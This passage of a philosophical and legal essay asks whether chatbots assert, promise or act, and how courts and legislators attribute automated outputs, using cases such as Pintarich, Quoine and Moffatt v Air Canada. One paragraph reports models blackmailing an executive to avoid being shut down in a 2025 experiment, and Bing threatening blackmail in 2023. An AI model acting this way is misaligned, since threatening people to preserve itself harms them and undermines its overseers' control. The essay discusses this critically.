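where "do" means that somebody intervenes to make the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. The correlation fits both "prayer → rain" and "prayer ← drought → rain", so it can't tell us which is right. Pearl concludes that nobody can learn causes from correlations without some causal assumptions to start from, and that standard language models start with none.

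Tiehen adds that understanding minds means having a causal theory of them, which includes principles such as "fear causes flight". On this view, a system that can't understand causes has no concept of belief. He also assumes that speech acts require the kind of intention Grice described, which is to affect what people think or do by getting them to recognise that intention. A church's chatbot could write "Please God, make it rain" whenever a user mentioned a drought, but Tiehen says it wouldn't be praying, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand its words and respond.

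The first problem with this argument is in Pearl's part of it. Church records only list what happened, but the text that language models learn from was written by people who already had beliefs about causes. It includes explanations of correlations and reports of experiments in which someone intervened. Most people know that smoking causes cancer because they have read or heard it, not because they have run a trial. Tiehen could reply that a reader must already have the idea of a cause to understand such reports. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from Pearl's point about correlations.

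Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of understanding minds. In his figures, from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on questions about characters with false beliefs. On questions with six layers of mental states (one person knows that another believes that a third wants, and so on), it got 93% right and human adults 82%. Tiehen suggests that the models learn how words like "belief" and "want" go together in text. Models have those words in the text, while people have to infer beliefs they can't see. This explanation could fit almost any score, so newer and better scores wouldn't refute him.

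His other reply is that if language models understood minds, they would use that understanding to get what they wanted, for example by lying or making threats. He found the evidence for this very weak, but newer evidence can test the prediction. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing told a philosopher that it could blackmail him, but it did nothing further.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he changed his mind. Tiehen says that if models regularly did such things, this would be far more compelling evidence than any test score. The experiment doesn't show that they do so regularly, because the researchers deliberately left them few other ways to achieve their goals. But the absence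 of threats in ordinary use isn't strong evidence for Tiehen's view either, since developers train models not to threaten people, and a system could understand people without threatening them.

The experiment is also relevant to Butlin and Viebahn's view that chatbots don't care about anything. A model that tries to prevent its own shutdown behaves as if something matters to it, though it may only be continuing a familiar kind of story about machines.

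Tiehen doesn't argue for his premise that speech acts require intentions about minds, and he accepts that people who reject it can reject his conclusion too. On one rival theory, an assertion expresses a belief, and a speaker might express one without having the concept of belief. Small children are a reason to take this theory seriously. Williams and Bayne note that children under three arguably can't think about other people's mental states in the way Grice's account requires, yet seem to tell us things.

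### Hanging up on a machine

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that language models assert, but for a moral reason. He thinks it isn't enough to say that they lack beliefs and intentions, because a defender could call their statements "quasi-assertions" and argue that these inform people just as assertions do. An airport announcement, for example, is equally useful whether an employee or a computer makes it.

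Almotahari answers that people pass on knowledge in a special way when a conversation goes well. The speaker has "discursive respect" for the hearer, meaning she gives proper weight to what he wants to find out and chooses her words accordingly. Because a conversation is a joint enterprise, the hearer ought to respect her in return. Otherwise he would benefit from cooperation without doing his share.

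A customer who walks off while a clerk is in the middle of a sentence owes the clerk an explanation or an apology, but she owes a refund system nothing if she closes the browser while its reply is still appearing. Almotahari infers that the system can't have had discursive respect for her, since she would then have owed it respect in return. Asserting requires the ability to cooperate in this way, so he concludes that present language models can't assert. People may still learn from them, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

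The judgement about the browser seems right, but there is another explanation for it. Perhaps the customer owes the system nothing because nothing she does could wrong it, however carefully it fits its answers to her questions. Almotahari would say that a disposition isn't respect unless it gives its owner a claim to respect. He suggests that this claim depends on vulnerability, since rudeness can make a person feel small.

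But the imagined person whom nothing could harm or upset could teach a child to read and pay close attention to what the child wanted to know. It would be strange to say that she showed the child no respect merely because nobody could hurt her feelings. Almotahari offers vulnerability as only one possible basis for the claim, so he could look for another, but he would then have to show that machines lack it too.

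His premise that language models are incapable of discursive respect is explicitly about present-day models. He supports it partly with a remark from 2024 that training aims at plausible text, whether or not it is true. The remark was already incomplete, because Butlin and Viebahn discussed models with further training for correctness. Developers have since relied more on that general kind of training. This change does not weaken the argument about the browser in the same way, because a model could answer every question correctly without anyone owing it patience.

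Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense that excludes what very young children say. He does not object to calling a chatbot's statements assertions in the everyday sense, so his conclusion is narrower than it first appears.

### Speaking for the shop

The customer may not care whether the system can assert anything, as long as the shop takes responsibility for the message. On the proxy view, the shop asserts that it has refunded her, and the system only speaks for the shop. Philip Nickel, who proposed a version of this view in 2013, compared artificial speech to an eight-year-old girl making a request for her father when he sends her to buy flour.

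Williams and Bayne object that when someone chats with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody is in the father's position. This objection doesn't apply to the refund system, which works for one shop and follows that shop's instructions. The system is more like Green and Michel's example, in which a police department uses a computer to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever the computer issues.

It is harder to see how the shop could have endorsed a message in advance when the system adds something new. Suppose it tells the customer that a fire at the courier's depot destroyed her parcel. There was no fire, and nobody at the shop has ever thought about one, so nobody there meant the sentence in Grice's sense. But if asserting is committing oneself to the truth of what one says, the shop may still have asserted it, because people can commit themselves to things they haven't considered, as a manager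 does by signing a letter without reading it.

Even so, it would be odd to say that the manager told the customer about the fire. It would be odder still to accuse her of lying, although she might well have lied if she had written the sentence herself. The proxy view explains who has to correct the message better than it explains who made the claim. A shop that adds a notice saying its assistant can make mistakes also seems to withdraw part of the endorsement the view relies on.

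Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a prepared statement only conveys another person's assertion. A spokeswoman who decides for herself how to present her employer's position makes her own assertions about what he thinks, and needs whatever abilities assertion requires. The refund system has no prepared statement to read out, so it looks more like the spokeswoman. If so, the proxy view still leaves open whether the system can assert.

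It may still be right about the shop, since an employer can be answerable for what his spokeswoman says even though the words and assertions are hers.

### Who promised Friday?

"The money will arrive by Friday" could be a forecast or a promise. If the money comes the following Monday, someone who made a forecast was mistaken, whereas someone who made a promise has let the customer down. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, stresses that promises create obligations to particular people. If he promises to mow your lawn, you can hold him to it in a way that a passer-by can't. So if the sentence is a promise, somebody has an obligation to this customer to make sure her money arrives on time.

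It is hard to see how the system could owe her this. It has no money of its own to compensate her for a delay. The loop stops once the system has sent the message, and the system does nothing about Friday unless she writes again.

These facts don't quite prove that the system hasn't promised, because people also forget their promises and make ones they can't keep. Even someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has made a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an abuse, as opposed to a misfire, where no speech act takes place, as when someone tries to name a ship without the authority to do so. But the person who never meant to come to lunch now owes somebody an apology, and in this respect the system is more like the person talking in her sleep. Unlike hers, its words fit the situation and may be a good guide to when the money will come, but that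 isn't enough to make them a promise.

The shop can be bound by a promise much more easily than the system can. It has the money, and it can chase a late payment and compensate the customer. Even when a clerk writes the sentence, the promise that matters is the shop's, because nobody expects her to pay the 40 pounds out of her wages. A shop that prints "Refunds within five days" on its website can also make a promise to customers it has never heard of. If Friday falls within the five days, the customer has the shop's promise whether or not the system can make one.

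For a company, then, promising can be easier than asserting. The shop can be obliged to pay this customer by Friday without having any belief about her, but it is doubtful whether it can tell her about a fire that nobody there has thought of. She could still learn something from a sentence that nobody asserted, as she might from a clock, whereas a promise that binds nobody is no more useful to her than a forecast.

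A shop's general policy can't cover everything a system might write. Löhr imagines a digital assistant that gets the time of a film wrong and then says, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." The company could promise to improve its product, but it can't be careful on the assistant's behalf. Löhr thinks chatbots leave a gap, because we look for someone to hold responsible and find nobody suitable. He denies that pointing to the owners fills this gap. He concludes that we must either deny that these machines really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers to broaden it.

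His main reason is that we have only words such as "promise" and "apologise" to describe what chatbots do, and these words imply obligations. But we can say that a system produced the kind of sentence people use to make promises, without saying that it made one. Broadening the idea of responsibility would let the user say that the assistant had broken its word, but it wouldn't make the assistant more careful. If the broken promise were about money, she would still need a person or a company to pay. It is a separate question whether the law would make them pay, as a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger.

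### What would change for people

Someone who receives a job offer by email often can't tell whether a person wrote it. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, argues that this creates a dilemma for speech act theory. Philosophers usually hold that a speech act requires the speaker to have a certain intention. The main alternative is that it requires the audience to take it in the right way, which is called uptake, but philosophers typically explain uptake as recognising the speaker's intention. So if we keep the usual theory, the reader can no longer be confident that anyone has offered her a job. If she responds only to messages she knows a person wrote, people lose much of their ability to make promises and offers online. But if she is right to treat every such message as a real offer, speech acts don't require intentions, and people may also perform them unintentionally.

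Keeping the usual theory may cause fewer problems than Cousens suggests. An offer can exist even if the reader is unsure whether anyone has made it, and the reader can telephone the company to check. People had to make the same kind of check when a letter might be forged. This answer is less helpful if speech acts depend on uptake, because the reader's doubt could then prevent a message from being an offer even if a person wrote it and meant it.

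Cousens prefers to drop the requirement of intention. He proposes that an utterance is a promise, an order or an assertion because of what it contributes to the conversational score, David Lewis's term for a running record of a conversation, including what the participants can now take for granted. On this view, "I have refunded you" could be an assertion because the customer can then treat the refund as settled and complain if it never comes.

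The telegraph clerk who keyed "seventy" instead of "sixty" might then have sent a real order for seventy crates of oranges, although neither she nor the merchant intended one. That isn't absurd, since suppliers have to be able to rely on telegrams. A harder case is a woman who makes a promise in her sleep and whose husband, thinking she is awake, believes her. Cousens needs a rule that keeps the sleeper's words off the score, and it can't simply be that she didn't mean them.

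If asserting is always intentional, as Davidson thought, a single real assertion by the refund system would show that it had done something intentionally. If Cousens is right that asserting need not be intentional, the assertion would not show this, because the system could assert that it had refunded the customer, and even promise her the money by Friday, without having acted at all.

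## Automated decisions and contracts in law: whose act it is when nobody understood

A shop's refund system sends a customer a message that no employee reads. Philosophers can leave open whether anyone asserted or promised anything by it, but a judge who has to decide whether the shop owes the customer money can't. Judges and legislators usually settle such questions by attribution, which lets them treat an event as the act of someone who knew nothing about it. Attribution is harder when a legal rule depends on what someone thought or knew, because perhaps nobody thought anything about the matter.

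### A letter its sender hadn't read

In November 2014, an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed about 821,000 dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest, and an officer, Ian Celantano, handled the request. Pintarich and Celantano remembered a telephone call in early December differently, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017). Celantano noted at the time that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and asking for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

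Celantano then keyed some information into one of hundreds of computer templates, and the resulting letter went out on 8 December without his reading it. It offered to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including an estimate of the interest. Celantano couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got there. It was clear, but nobody had meant it, as with the telegram that ordered seventy crates of oranges. Celantano had the legal power to waive so much interest, but he didn't think he was allowed to, because an office policy set a limit of 75,000 dollars for officers at his level.

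Pintarich's bank lent him money on the strength of the letter, and he paid on time. The following May, the tax office told him he still owed $344,604.90 in interest. In 2016 it agreed to waive a small part of this. Pintarich asked the court to set that decision aside, arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 to waive the interest and couldn't decide the matter again.

Pintarich lost at trial, and the Federal Court of Australia dismissed his appeal by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires someone to reach that conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until 30 January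 to pay. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise often. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

Justice Kerr dissented because he thought Celantano had made a decision, though not the one he intended. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing that it had come back with the wrong words, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision. A court's order is also a decision even when it fails to express what the judges intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips. Kerr would ask whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would take the result to be a decision. He added that government departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk without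 any human mental process, so the legal idea of a decision had to change.

### Whether the tax office decided anything

The majority's test resembles the standard theory of action, which combines an inner state with an outward movement. But the two judges did not deny that Celantano acted. He intentionally sent a letter about payment, so on Davidson's account sending a letter that offered too much was also his action. The majority must therefore think that waiving a debt is like lying, which a person can only do intentionally. Kerr treats waiving a debt more like paying somebody, which a clerk can do by pressing the wrong key.

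The wording of the tax law gives the majority some support. The Commissioner may waive this kind of interest only if he is "satisfied" of certain things, for example that special circumstances make the waiver fair, and it is hard to be satisfied of something without thinking about it. But Kerr distinguishes between a defective decision and no decision. If an official decides without the thought that the law requires, a court may set the decision aside, but the official has still made one. The tax office chose not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision, and argued instead that no decision had been made.

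Kerr's examples don't quite fit the facts, though. A judge whose order contains a slip has still made up their mind about the case, but nobody had made up their mind about Pintarich's interest. Kerr also relies on a case that seems closer, in which two organisations asked a local council for permission to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court held that by granting one application the council had also refused the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal. But the council could not grant both applications, whereas Celantano could give Pintarich more time to pay and leave the interest for later.

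Kerr's test resembles Luhmann's view that an event becomes an action when observers attribute it to someone. But it avoids the difficulty about storms and angry gods, because it also requires the supposed decision-maker to have authority. Kerr says that someone who received a tax demand from a dog catcher could safely ignore it.

The majority and Kerr disagree about whether officials can exercise a power without using their minds, and neither opinion depends on whether machines understand anything. The template understood nothing, but even if a language model had weighed every argument in the accountant's letter before waiving the interest, the majority would presumably still have found no decision. Parliament gave the power to the Commissioner, and neither he nor any of his delegates would have reached a conclusion. Kerr could have found a decision even if the program understood nothing.

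During the appeal, Pintarich also tried to add claims based on contract and on estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on. The judges ruled unanimously that he had raised them too late. He might have lost on those grounds too, but the argument would have focused more on what the letter led him to believe than on what Celantano was thinking.

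### Trading at 250 times the market rate

Contract law generally holds people to what their words and conduct reasonably conveyed, whatever they privately meant. Two programs can therefore make a binding contract for their owners without anyone being aware of it at the time. What somebody knew matters mainly when one side tries to escape the contract because of a mistake.

This happened in *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most of the offers on it disappeared. B2C2's programmer had foreseen that there might one day be too few offers to calculate a price from. For that case he had set a default price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin,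 so the default was

10 / 0.04 = 250

times as high. Quoine's software was meanwhile closing the accounts of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether for them from B2C2 at roughly the default price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts didn't bind its customers, because they had bought by mistake and B2C2 had known it. Since no person had made the trades, the court had to choose whose knowledge counted. The majority chose what the programmer knew between writing the program and the time it made the contracts. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to take advantage of that. They found that he hadn't, so Quoine had broken its contract with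 B2C2 by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, the only judge to dissent, thought any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, B2C2 shouldn't have kept the gain just because no trader was watching.

The majority looked for a human act and traced its consequences forward to the trades, much as in the accordion effect. This works for B2C2's program because the programmer had chosen the price. The trial judge had compared such programs to a kitchen blender, though he expected the law to develop if computers could one day be said to have minds of their own.

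The rule becomes hard to apply well before that point. Suppose the shop uses a language model to buy its stock, and the model accepts a supplier's offer of a thousand coats for a pound. The engineers never thought about coats, so asking what they knew about the price helps little. Mance's question is easier to answer, because any reasonable buyer would see that the supplier had made a mistake.

### Chatbots in court

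When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It found this remarkable and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

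This result fits the proxy view, on which a company speaks through its chatbot, but the tribunal didn't need to find that the airline had asserted anything. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and a company can fail to do that even when no person wrote the inaccurate sentence. Pintarich lost because nobody at the tax office had thought about the interest, whereas the airline's failure to check what the chatbot told Moffatt would, if anything, have helped his case.

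In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. Megan Garcia sued the company after her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech covered the chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that she wasn't yet prepared to hold that the output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so it never made a final ruling on the question.

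Even a final ruling might not have settled whether chatbots perform speech acts. A court could protect their output for the sake of the people who read it, or as the company's own expression, without finding that the chatbots asserted anything. A refusal to protect the output wouldn't have shown that chatbots don't perform speech acts, because the First Amendment doesn't protect some speech acts, such as serious threats.

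### Writing attribution into law

Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance whose act an automated output is. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. The parties may agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, what the system does is the act of the person who used it for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

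A separate article covers cases like *Quoine*. It prevents a party from relying on an automated action if that party knew, or should have known, that the other party couldn't reasonably have expected it. Quoine's customers surely didn't expect to pay 250 times the market rate, but the judges could still have disagreed about whether B2C2 should have known this when nobody there was watching.

Australian legislators have done something similar for official decisions. Kerr mentioned a 2011 law on business names that treats a program's decision as that of a government agency. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) reports 46 such provisions as of 2024. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, advises departments that a computer system needs express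 authority from Parliament to make a decision under legislation. The legislation must also nominate someone with ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually a minister or the head of an agency, typically by stating that this person "is taken" to have made it.

From 10 December 2026, many organisations in Australia, including private companies, will have a related duty. They must disclose in their privacy policies that they use programs to make decisions about people, if the decisions could significantly affect those people's rights or interests. The duty falls on whoever "arranged for" the program. The national privacy regulator illustrates this phrase in the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) with examples, including a business that hires a software company to approve or decline refunds automatically. A company that only develops and hosts such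 software may simply be operating it rather than arranging for it. In Australia, then, if a 40-pound refund is significant enough to count, the duty would fall on the shop and probably not on the firm that built its system.

### Automating a state of mind

The most ambitious Australian provisions concern the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with disabilities. Under a bill the government introduced in 2026, the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange for computer programs to take administrative action on her behalf. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), this includes action that involves exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that someone has met a requirement. Brennan and her co-authors knew of no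 earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised automated systems to make discretionary decisions.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a lower house amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the changes moved in the Senate on 18 August, none of which concern automation. Parliament passed the bill the next day, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). It is now in force as Act No. 66 of 2026.

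The procedure that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes is more modest than a declaration that programs have states of mind, though Parliament may seem to have made one. Before a program can take action of this kind, the chief executive must issue a standard operating procedure that works like a decision tree. For example, the outcome is always yes if circumstances A, B, C or D are present, and always no if E, F, G or H are present. Any other case goes to a human. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and the chief executive must be satisfied that the procedure reflects how she would decide. A program might approve a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the claimant's existing plan.

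On this account, only the chief executive forms a state of mind, and she forms it in advance, about a kind of claim. Like the shop's manager, she may never have heard of the person whose claim the program decides. Being satisfied that people should generally get a certain cheap shower chair isn't quite the same as being satisfied that this claimant should get one.

The difference will seldom matter for routine claims but can matter for unusual ones. Brennan and colleagues imagine a benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. A program can look up who is a citizen, but somebody has to judge the risk of poverty from a person's circumstances. Brennan and colleagues recommend that programs generally not exercise discretion or form states of mind under the Act, except where this clearly benefits the person affected.

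The government can reply that cases outside the listed circumstances go to a human. This is a good answer when a case is unusual because it doesn't match the list. But a claim can match the list exactly and still be unusual in a way the list doesn't mention, and then no person will look at it.

A law like this might not have helped Pintarich. According to the department's memorandum, officials don't generally need special authority to use a program just to send a notice, and Celantano was using the template for little more than that. Even if Parliament had authorised the program to decide about interest, a power like the chief executive's would have let the tax office replace the decision. The chief executive may replace a program's action whenever she is satisfied that it isn't correct or preferable, and the replacement can take effect from the day of the original. Pintarich would have had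 a real decision in his favour, but he could still have lost its benefit after borrowing the money.

### Answering for an event and doing it

Under the disability legislation, a program's action counts "for all purposes" as the chief executive's, but two details of the scheme suggest that she isn't the one who acted. Officials normally can't review a decision they were involved in making, yet the drafters made clear that this doesn't stop the chief executive from personally reviewing a decision that a program made in her name. That would be strange if she had really considered the case the first time. And when she replaces a program's decision with effect from an earlier day, she changes the legal position on that day without changing what she did then.

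Attribution doesn't show that the machine did nothing, either. When a clerk refunds a customer, the refund is legally the shop's, but the clerk still acted. The shop answers for her because she was doing its work, and it could answer for its refund system for the same reason, whether or not the system can act. The legal rules also cover very different kinds of programs, so they can't show which ones act. Australia's privacy regulator counts both fixed rules and machine learning as computer programs, and UNCITRAL's rule of attribution is the same for a drinks machine as for a system that understands every clause of a contract.

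*Moffatt* also doesn't show that Air Canada's chatbot did nothing. A chatbot can't own money or defend itself in court, so there would be little point in holding it liable even if it could act. A three-year-old who draws on a neighbour's car acts intentionally, but nobody expects her to pay for the damage.

What goes on inside a machine could still affect who wins a case. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees know. If the shop's purchasing system could really know that the supplier had mispriced its coats, a court might treat the shop as knowing it too, and the supplier might escape the contract. The judges in *Quoine* didn't have to consider this, because nobody claimed that B2C2's program knew anything.
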